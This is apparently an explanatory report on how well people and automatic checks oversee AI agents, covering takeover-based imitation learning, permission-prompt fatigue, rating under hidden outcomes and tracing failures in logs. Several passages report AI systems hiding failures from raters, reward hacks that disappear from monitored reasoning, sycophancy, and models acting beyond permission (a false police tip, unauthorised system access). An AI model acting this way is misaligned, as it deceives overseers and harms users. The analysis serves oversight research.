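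For agents that handle files and email, the time per decision, t, is also much larger, because reading a proposed file transfer takes longer than glancing at a Pong paddle. Hossain and colleagues tested several ways of presenting such requests, and with the most effective format, reviewers took a median of 33.2 seconds per decision. At that speed, reviewing even the 19,920 observations from Pong would take 184 hours.

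### Who holds the controls?

Takeover methods don't require the person to judge each action separately, but they need a rule for who is in control at any moment. HG-DAgger leaves that decision to a human expert, who in its driving experiments took control by turning the steering wheel and handed it back by pressing a button. Only the expert's actions in between were added to the training data. In a footnote, Kelly and colleagues rule out using the method in domains where the expert cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations.

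SafeDAgger, from 2017, automates the decision about whether the learner keeps control. The learner does so only if a second model predicts that its action would be close to the expert's (described in Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*). EnsembleDAgger, a later variant, trains several versions of the policy and lets the learner act only if they roughly agree and their average is close to the expert's action.

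Disagreement between versions of a policy shows that a situation is unfamiliar, but not whether it is dangerous. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) reports two failures of this measure in a driving simulator. It raised no alarm when the car in front turned suddenly, although the expert thought a takeover was necessary, and it triggered a request for help on a curve that the agent could handle.

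AIM is meant to learn when the expert would intervene. The expert watches the first two runs and takes over as needed. A model then learns to give high scores to the agent's actions where they differ from the expert's, and low scores to the expert's own actions. Training also passes the scores back to earlier steps, so that the agent can request a takeover before it makes the mistake. Without this feature, the success rate in the driving test fell from 0.82 to 0.57.

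They compared the methods on the driving task and on a grid of rooms with doors, and allowed each method at most 2,000 steps of the expert's time.

| Method | Who starts a takeover | Success in driving | Success in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Nobody | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| HG-DAgger | The expert | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Thrifty-DAgger | The agent, in states it finds uncertain | 0.58 | 0.42 |
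| AIM | The agent, when it predicts that the expert would step in | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The expert itself | – | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The budget counts every step at which the expert has to watch. HG-DAgger's expert watches all the time, so its agent got only 2,000 steps of driving practice. The AIM agent got about 7,700, and the expert was not watching for about 5,800 of them. This is a reasonable way to measure the expert's effort, but an irreversible error could happen during any of those unwatched steps. Cai and colleagues also used a trained neural network as the expert, assumed that it behaves correctly, and did not test the method with people.

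People need time to respond when control switches between them and an agent. In *CubeDAgger*, Kobayashi (2026) tried to teach a four-legged robot to scoop up three balls with a net. Under EnsembleDAgger's rule, the operator had to exaggerate commands to regain control. When control then switched abruptly, the operator could not adjust fast enough and the robot hit walls. CubeDAgger blends the operator's command with several suggestions from the agent and gives more weight to whichever seems more reliable. After 30 minutes of interaction, the trained robot scooped up all three balls in 8 of 15 test runs.

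Blending works for movements because a command halfway between two steering commands is often sensible too. It would be useless for the storage agent, because an email is either sent or not.

### Noticing, reacting and staying silent

Most takeover methods assume that the overseer notices the error, reacts in time, and leaves the agent alone only when its action is good. All three assumptions fail fairly often.

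In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), human experts supervised an agent in simulation and sometimes didn't react in time. At other times, they saw the agent slowly making a mistake and waited to see whether it would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. The researchers also expect reactions to come later as the agent improves, because experts come to trust it with small errors.

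Late takeovers also teach the agent less. If a robot drifts off its path and the expert grabs the controls just before it hits a tree, the recording shows how to avoid a tree but not how to stay on the path. Zhu and colleagues ask the expert roughly how late each takeover was, then estimate which earlier actions caused the error. In their simulations, this led to fewer crashes than methods that ignore the delay. The method makes later runs safer, but it doesn't prevent the crash or near-crash in the run where the expert took over late.

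Some errors happen too quickly for a person to stop. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) tested HG-DAgger on two simulated robot arms. For an arm that moves in a plane, five rounds of expert takeovers raised the success rate from 68.0% with cloning alone to 87.3%. For an arm that has to reach an engine lever through a narrow gap, two rounds barely changed the rate, from 58.0% to 58.1%. Most of the second arm's failures were collisions within the first second, so the takeovers covered few of the situations that mattered. The expert was a planning program with inside information from the simulator, so a person would presumably have done no better.

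Software agents seldom crash within a second, but people also check on them less often. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Even ten steps can be too long to wait, because in the failed coding runs that Shen and colleagues analysed, the point of no return came a median of six steps after the largest drop in the agent's chance of success. A person who checked only every tenth step would miss a six-step window four times out of ten.

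There may also be nobody to take over. Lemmel and colleagues argue that deployed robots rarely have an expert at hand when conditions change, for instance when a sensor fails after a week of unattended operation.

The assumption about silence causes a different kind of damage, because it affects what the system learns. HIRL stores every action that the person lets through as an example of a safe one. An earlier method, which Zhu and colleagues extend, likewise treats states without a takeover as good. **So if the overseer misses an error, the system not only lets it happen but also learns that it was acceptable.**

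### How well people vet language-model agents

Many language-model agents ask for permission before they run a command or send a message. This is a form of blocking. The agent waits for an answer, so a slow reaction does no harm, but the person still has to notice that something is wrong.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited by an outside vendor, worked on coding tasks with the company's coding agent in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

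Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own files. But the decline over a session is harder to explain this way, since the testers had no more at stake in the first ten minutes than in the last.

People do better when reviewing is their whole job, but their performance is still disappointing. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each use one of four interfaces to approve or deny 12 requests, half of which were unsafe.

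| What the reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact command as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

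Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. It is uncertain whether organising the same facts better also helped, because the range of plausible effects includes zero. When the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the combined statement. On average, half the requests these volunteers saw were unsafe. Real users see unsafe requests far less often and have other work to do, so they probably miss a larger share of them.

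Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably harmless, so a high rate isn't a failure in itself. But other evidence suggests that many people have stopped reading them. This is *approval fatigue*, the tendency to pay less attention to requests the more of them there are. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describe giving up on reviewing requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Others turn the prompts off, and a quarter of interactive sessions with Anthropic's agent start in a mode that skips permission checks.

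*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had approved the actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action (some cases involved both problems). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

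Even people who check an agent's work may check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily noticed defects that made a test fail. They often missed silent defects while feeling confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem. More checking of the same kind would not have exposed these hidden errors.

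### How much oversight is enough?

Anthropic's solution resembles the last stage of HIRL, where a classifier takes over from the person. But Anthropic's classifier is a language model that applies written criteria, and it was not built by copying users' decisions. This is an advantage, because errors that a person misses become wrong labels in the training data. If HIRL's overseer had caught only 13.6% of catastrophes, about 104 of the 120 in the Pong training data would have been labeled "safe".

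In the experiment with the testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It did slightly worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, missing 17% of them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

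A tired person adds little protection beyond what the classifier provides. The classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Together they would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. A person who saw only a few prompts might do better, but the experiment didn't test that.

The earlier example of a policy that runs for 100 steps, with a 1% chance of a fatal error at each one, can show how such rates affect irreversible errors. We assume that an overseer stops a fixed share of these errors and that the misses are independent.

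| Overseer | Share of fatal errors stopped | Runs with a permanent error |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 63% |
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 58% |
| Hossain and colleagues' reviewers, short description | 45.0% | 42% |
| Hossain and colleagues' reviewers, combined statement | 75.8% | 22% |
| Anthropic's classifier | 89.0% | 10% |
| What a 1% risk would require | 99.0% | 1% |

The shares come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the overseers. The table does show that the target is demanding, since an overseer who stops three out of four fatal errors still leaves permanent damage in about one run in five. In practice, misses also tend to cluster, because a user who has switched off the prompts will miss every error in the session.

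Asking people less often may work better. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to object to, but people probably also read them more carefully. In Anthropic's earlier analysis, 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. If a tool could identify such actions in advance and requested approval only for them, a session of 1,000 actions would produce about eight prompts, few enough for someone to read properly.

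## What goes wrong when feedback is given before the consequences are visible?

A person answering a permission prompt judges an action before it takes effect. Much of the feedback that trains language models comes later, when a person or another model rates finished work. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare two outputs and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

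Raters can only score what they know at the time. The storage agent described earlier reported 200 archived files when the command had failed on 12, and training on the administrator's approval makes similar reports more likely. If the agent had done the same work and reported the 12 failures, it would probably have received a lower rating. An agent can therefore earn a higher rating by doing better work or by making its failures harder to see, and the second may be easier. It can learn to hide failures without intending to deceive, because training reinforces whatever came before a high rating.

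### A rater who sees only the log

Lang, Foote and colleagues worked out the theory in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can discard the error messages, so a rater who sees an empty log has to guess whether there was an error. They assume the rater forms a belief about what happened and rates the run by its average value under that belief, while the developers train the agent as if the rater had seen everything.

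In a small example, the storage agent archives files successfully 80% of the time, and each success is worth 10. A failure that appears in the log is worth 4, because the administrator runs the command again. A failure that nobody sees is worth −30, because the files are missing when someone needs them. The administrator suspects that 5% of clean logs come from failed runs, so they rate a clean log at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8.

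| What the agent does | Average rating | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps an ordinary log | 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 |
| Suppresses error messages | 8 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 |
| Documents every step, at a cost of 1 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

The worst policy gets the best rating. Suppressing errors improves the agent's rating as long as the administrator prefers a clean log to a visible failure, which here means suspecting that fewer than 15% of clean logs hide a failure. An administrator who knew that 20% of this agent's clean logs hide one would rate them at 2, and suppressing errors would no longer improve the rating.

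The agent in the last row wastes effort reassuring the administrator. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, and they call the behaviour in the second row *deceptive inflation*. They prove that a policy with the best possible rating shows at least one of the two if it is worse than the truly best policy. The proof uses the fact that a policy's average rating minus its true value equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. If the top-rated policy has a lower true value than the best policy, this difference is larger for the top-rated policy, so the rater overestimates it more or underestimates it less than the best policy.

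More ratings of the same kind may not help. The rating of 8 for a clean log combines the value of a success with the value of a hidden failure, and repeating it doesn't separate the two. Lang and colleagues find that modelling the rater's beliefs can solve this in some cases, but in others several different sets of values fit the ratings equally well.

### A rater who has to predict the outcome

An administrator who distrusts the log can count the files, but no one can check consequences that have not happened yet. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with chatbots that advise people on what to buy. The value of such advice depends on what the customer does with it and how the purchase turns out, so someone who rates the conversation as it ends has to predict the outcome, largely from what the chatbot has just told them.

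They distinguish two quantities, which look like this in simplified notation:

foresight value = average of U(s) over states s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of U(s) over states s drawn from P(s)

U(s) is how well things turn out for the customer from state s, z is the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and b is what the customer then believes about the world. P is the estimate of a *world model*, which predicts what will happen. Because the chatbot's words affect z and therefore b, it can raise the foresight value just by making the customer more optimistic, without improving the outcome. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

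In one test conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Two of the three models had it, at $1,438 and $1,860. The listing for the third, at $1,010, did not include its resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said the $1,010 set had 8K, and the customer bought it. Such a customer leaves happy and may give a top rating.

### Showing the outcome before asking for the rating

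The direct remedy would be to wait until the customer has used the television. But waiting is slow, and for riskier advice it would mean exposing people to real harm in order to collect data. Liang and colleagues simulate the wait instead:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A world model predicts the outcome, such as whether the television has 8K.
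3. The evaluator sees this outcome and only then rates the conversation.
4. The developers train the chatbot on these ratings with a standard algorithm.

The world model's input does not include the conversation, so a false claim about the resolution can change which television the customer buys but not what the simulated television can do. The chatbot therefore gains nothing from the claim, even if the world model is the chatbot's own and somewhat inaccurate.

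With *oracle hindsight*, the evaluator learns everything relevant, including what the other products offered. With *partial hindsight*, it learns only what a real customer would, such as whether the chosen product meets the requirement.

Partial hindsight collects feedback after the outcome, but it still misses errors that show only in comparison with what the customer did not choose. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model was suitable, and the customer bought it. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, but the claim was also false. The racks did adjust, so the customer had no reason to complain and never learned that the other model was $180 cheaper.

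How far ahead the simulation looks matters too. Liang and colleagues assume that each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is slightly less than 1. If the evaluator sees N steps of consequences, everything after that can change the comparison between two outputs by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest reward a step can have. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 99 if the evaluator sees no later steps, 36 after 100 steps and 0.65 after 500. The rating approaches the ideal one as N grows, but the simulation has to last longer than the harm takes to appear. In the storage run where an action at step 7 caused a payroll failure at step 40, a simulation that stopped at step 30 would have given the agent a good rating.

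### What hindsight changed

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as advisers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. They used a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, both to simulate the customer and as the world model. For each task, they collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation.

They scored true utility as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. (The dishwasher customer would get 770/950, or 0.81.) These are the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

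| How the evaluator gave feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome (partial hindsight) | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| The same, with the chatbot's own smaller model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied. The table shows results for PPO, an algorithm that keeps scoring new answers from the model during training. Immediate feedback did somewhat less damage under DPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons and gave a utility of −0.51. One would expect this difference if the harm comes from optimising a faulty measure, because PPO can search for new ways to score well on it.

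The researchers then had 200 people each chat with one of the two trained chatbots about a single purchase. Participants rated the chatbot twice. Between the two ratings, those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
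| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same ratings before the outcome. A company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot, and might have chosen the worse one because it scored 0.05 higher. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these early ratings had no significant correlation with true utility, so collecting more of them would not have revealed the problem.

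The study is limited evidence about real decisions because the purchases were imaginary, participants spent only about five minutes on it, and it covered just ten shopping scenarios. But the difference in regret is large, and customers spending real money would probably regret a bad purchase more.

### When the simulator is wrong

In the last row of the first results table, the smaller simulator predicted outcomes less accurately, but utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. Random prediction errors mostly add noise to the ratings.

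Consistent errors are more dangerous. If the simulator, like the sandbox, has no client who might open the shared folder, training reinforces moving salary spreadsheets there. Keeping the conversation out of the simulator stops the chatbot from using what it says to get a more favourable prediction, but training can still reinforce actions whose results the simulator consistently overrates.

Shopping is also an easy case because the outcome is whether a product has a particular feature. Predicting what happens after an agent archives a renewal notice is much harder. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages may need simulations that adapt to the context.

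They checked their simulated customer against people in ten scenarios, with 30 participants in each. The model's preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches are still compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 26%. The check also covers only how customers behave, so it doesn't show whether the simulated outcomes are correct.

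Keeping the simulator independent is harder when the agent acts rather than advises, because the simulator needs the commands the agent ran to predict their effects. A sensible compromise would be to give the simulator those commands and the state of the storage, but not the agent's summary of what it did.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In the cases so far, the agent's work had a flaw that the rater couldn't see. In *goal misgeneralization*, the agent works skilfully and may report its work truthfully, but it pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

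The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often past the coin. Its behaviour in training had fitted "get the coin" and "go to the right" equally well, and the rewards had not distinguished between them.

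A storage agent can fail in the same way. Suppose that in the sandbox, every file that nobody had opened for two years was useless. The agent may learn to delete old files, although the developers wanted it to delete useless ones. In deployment, it deletes 340 old files, including the signed leases, and accurately reports that it deleted 340 old files. An administrator who reads the report sees a tidy folder and concludes that the agent did its job well.

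DAgger can't correct this in the sandbox, because the agent does what the expert would do in every state it reaches there. That leaves nothing to relabel. After deployment, corrections come from failures that somebody notices, which are an unrepresentative sample. Suppose the agent wrongly deletes 100 documents a month, and people ask for 30 of them within a week. Retraining on those 30 may teach it to keep documents in current use. If that prevents 90% of the errors people notice and none of the others, complaints fall from 30 to 3 a month, but wrong deletions fall only from 100 to 73. Most of those 73 are documents that no one will miss for a long time.

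Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer. Developers can do the same for a storage agent by adding old but valuable files to the sandbox. But they first have to think of the difference between the two goals, and they won't learn of it from a lack of complaints.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

In that example, correction leaves the unnoticed errors as they were, but it can also make such errors more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a mistake in the training of Google's Gemini models. A penalty for *reward hacks* had accidentally been acting on the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Reward hacks are ways to score well without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve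 the problem.

To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking | Up 26% |
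| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone monitoring the reasoning for such terms would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, but the solutions themselves indicated a rise of a quarter. If hacks increased in proportion to those features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126, and the silent ones among them rose from about 11 to 46.

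Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. This suggests the penalty caused the drop, though the evidence comes from one small run and one comparison.

The number of errors an overseer sees is the total number of errors multiplied by the share that is visible. **When visible errors fall after a correction, the overseer can't tell from the visible errors alone whether the agent is making fewer errors or the same errors have become harder to see.** Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

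The same applies to an administrator who gives a low rating whenever the storage agent reports a failure. It would be better to penalise the failure and reward the report. Developers also need some evidence they never train on, such as a random sample of runs in which a person checks the storage itself. If reported failures fall but failures in the sample do not, the correction has mainly changed what the agent reports.

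### Two late discoveries

A ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how problems caused by feedback on appearances can get past several layers of testing. The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably *sycophantic*. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched it based on the positive user data.

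The trial with users could not have been an independent check on the new reward, because both relied partly on whether people liked a response when they read it. Both would therefore favour flattery. In an earlier statement quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user may give a thumbs-up when ChatGPT encourages them to quit their job in anger, then regret quitting a month later, but the rating does not change.

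OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April, and the problem was clear by Sunday. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI found the problem quickly, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Restoring the old model also did not undo the effects of advice that people had already followed.

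The other case affected far fewer people, but those concerned took much longer to find out. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the site's tip form and indicated that it might have information about a killing. The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

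Success at such a task would normally also end with a submitted form, which may be part of why the error went unnoticed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes it in a group of incidents that the company says had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair here, but the spam filter kept the tip from investigators, and no overseer stepped in during those 81 days.

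Sometimes a search misses an error even though the evidence was recorded. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. A first search through about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. It missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth case, from January 2026, which the company found only in August. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity. Many companies that use agents could not afford such a search, and may not keep the transcripts it requires.

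### How many errors come before the discovery?

A late discovery matters most if the agent keeps working in the meantime. A simple estimate of the exposure is

further errors = decisions per day × error rate × detection delay in days

An agent that makes 50 decisions a day with a 2% error rate makes one error a day. If 60 days pass before anyone discovers the problem, it makes 60 further errors. Over the 81 days of the police tip, it would make 81.

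Even a short delay in discovering an error can do a lot of harm when a system has many users. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had just one conversation a week, there would be about 71 million conversations a day. If one in 1,000 contained harmful encouragement, there would have been about 143,000 such conversations in the two days between the complete rollout and the discovery.

The formula gives an average and assumes a constant error rate. It measures how often the agent errs, but not how severe each error is. Someone could repair 60 errors in a few hours if they were reversible, but each would be a permanent loss if they were not.

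Halving the delay reduces the exposure as much as halving the error rate does, but a lower error rate can also lengthen the delay. Suppose people notice errors only by chance, and each error has a 1% chance per day of being noticed. If the agent makes one error a day, the first discovery comes after about 13 days on average, when there are about 13 errors. If it makes one error every 100 days, the first discovery takes about 172 days, and there are about 1.7 errors. Making errors 100 times rarer reduces the number made before discovery by a factor of only about 7.5, because people have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong.

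A scheduled audit doesn't have this weakness. If the administrator checks the storage itself every week and recognises the errors, the delay is at most seven days, however rare the errors are. The agent that made 60 further errors would then make at most 7.

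## When a failure surfaces late, can the decision that caused it be found?

An audit may reveal that a folder of leases is gone without showing which decision caused the loss. That decision has to be found, because it is the one a label or a new rule must apply to. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later outcome. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent may act thousands of times before it receives any reward.

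### Why a late outcome teaches an agent so little

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually discount future rewards and losses by a factor γ per step, as in the analysis of simulated hindsight. In the 50-step storage run, the detection delay was 33 steps, from step 7 to step 40. With γ = 0.99, the loss still counts at 72% of its size when the algorithm evaluates step 7. After 1,000 steps, the factor is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. A loss of 1,000 then counts as 0.04, so the agent would learn to accept it to save 0.05 now.

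Raising γ to 0.9999 brings the factor back to 90%. But each action's score then includes the penalties from thousands of later steps, most of which the action did not affect.

Developers can also drop discounting and score every step by the final outcome. If a 50-step run loses the leases, all 50 actions get the same bad score. This is unbiased, because an action's average score over many runs approaches the true average outcome of taking it. It is also very noisy, because the other 49 actions affect the score. If putting an unopened folder in the trash raises the chance of a failed run from 50% to 60%, developers need about 200 runs with the action and 200 without it to make that difference twice its standard error. For a difference of one percentage point, they need about 20,000 of each to meet the same standard.

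### Charging the cost to earlier steps

RUDDER, a method that Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2019, turns one late outcome into many immediate ones:

1. The developers collect complete runs with their final outcomes.
2. They train a model to read a run step by step and predict the final cost after each step.
3. They charge each step with the change in the prediction at that step.

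If gₜ is the final cost predicted after step t, the charge for step t is gₜ − gₜ₋₁. Over a whole run, the charges add up to the last prediction minus the first.

Suppose the penalty for a lost lease is 100. The model predicts a penalty of 5 at the start of the run, 40 once the leases are in the trash at step 7, and 100 once the agent empties the trash at step 13. RUDDER assigns 35 to step 7, 60 to step 13 and nothing to step 40, when the clerk notices. The agent can learn from step 7 without waiting for the clerk.

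The analysis of DAgger puts nearly all of the loss on step 13, because it assumes that an expert acts after step 7. RUDDER puts more of the loss on step 7, because it predicts the outcome if the agent itself continues, and this agent often empties the trash.

RUDDER relies on strong assumptions. Developers must know the outcome when they train the predictor. If the clerk asks for the lease three weeks after the run ended, the run may already be labelled a success in the training data. They also need many runs with good and bad outcomes, and a record that contains whatever determines the outcome. The predictor learns correlations, so if the agent reads at step 5 that the backup is switched off, the predicted outcome worsens and RUDDER attributes the change to step 5, although reading the setting did no harm.

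Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *AgenTracer* that this approach is common in reinforcement learning, but that credit assignment remains largely unexplored for systems of cooperating language-model agents. One reason may be that it takes a lot of data, and a company that has just lost its leases has only one log.

### The decisive error in a ten-step log

Researchers who study logs of failed agent runs usually look for a single step, the *decisive error*. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the earliest step at which replacing the agent's action with a correct one, and leaving everything before it unchanged, would make the run succeed.

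In the following log, a storage agent has to free up space and then sort invoices by tenant, without losing any documents.

| Step | What the agent does | Role in the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the folders by size | None |
| 2 | Files a newsletter under the wrong year | First mistake, but harmless |
| 3 | Sees a folder called "scans_tmp" and notes, without opening it, that it holds temporary copies | Decisive error |
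| 4 | Moves the folder, which holds signed leases, to the trash | Follows from step 3 |
| 5 | Compresses old videos | None |
| 6 | Compresses old photos | None |
| 7 | Adds up the space it has freed | Point of no return: the storage system empties the trash right afterwards, on schedule |
| 8 | Starts to sort the invoices | None |
| 9 | Looks for a lease to check an address and gets "file not found" | Visible failure |
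| 10 | Reports that the tenant never had a lease | Follows from step 9 |

The agent does nothing wrong at step 7, and only someone who knows when the system empties the trash can tell that this step was the last chance to save the leases. Step 10 looks worst, but correcting it would make the report truthful without recovering the leases.

Whether step 3 is the decisive error depends on who acts after the correction. Zhang, Yin and colleagues adjust the later actions so that they are correct too. Taken literally, this makes step 2 decisive, because filing the newsletter properly and then doing everything else right saves the leases. In AgenTracer's version, the agents carry on by themselves after the correction. Correcting step 2 would then probably not save the leases, because the agent would still misjudge the folder at step 3.

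But agents are partly random, so a rerun sometimes succeeds by luck. AgenTracer's labelling procedure corrects one step at a time, starting from the beginning, and stops at the first rerun that succeeds. Suppose the decisive error is at step 20, and a rerun from any earlier step has a 10% chance of succeeding by luck. The chance that all 19 earlier reruns fail is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. In the other 86% of cases, the procedure labels an earlier step as the decisive error. The remedy is to repeat each rerun and compare success rates. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does something similar by resampling a step and measuring how far the distribution of outcomes shifts.

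### Who&When

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When to test whether language models can find decisive errors by reading logs. It contains logs of 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, which had tried to answer questions that require web searches and work with files. An algorithm assembled most of these systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours marking the responsible agent and the decisive step in every log.

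The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. With the *all-at-once* method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. With *step-by-step*, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it labels a mistake. With *binary search*, it decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this on that half until one step is left.

These are the percentages of correct answers when the model did not know the right answer to the original question:

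| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| All-at-once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step-by-step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Binary search | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

On the short logs, all three methods found the right step less often than a random guess would. Providing the right answer helped on these logs, raising the step-by-step method's accuracy to 25.5%, but no method exceeded 7.1% on the long logs even with the answer.

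The storage log suggests why both ways of reading fail. A model that reads step by step has to judge each action before its consequences appear, so it may stop at the misfiled newsletter. A model that reads the whole log at once sees the consequences, but it may pick the false statement at step 10 because that is more striking than the careless note at step 3.

An approximate answer may be enough for a person who has to search the log anyway. On the long logs, the all-at-once method came within five steps of the one that caused the failure 43% of the time, which is some help in a log of 60 steps. But in the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the exact step.

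### Accuracy in late 2026

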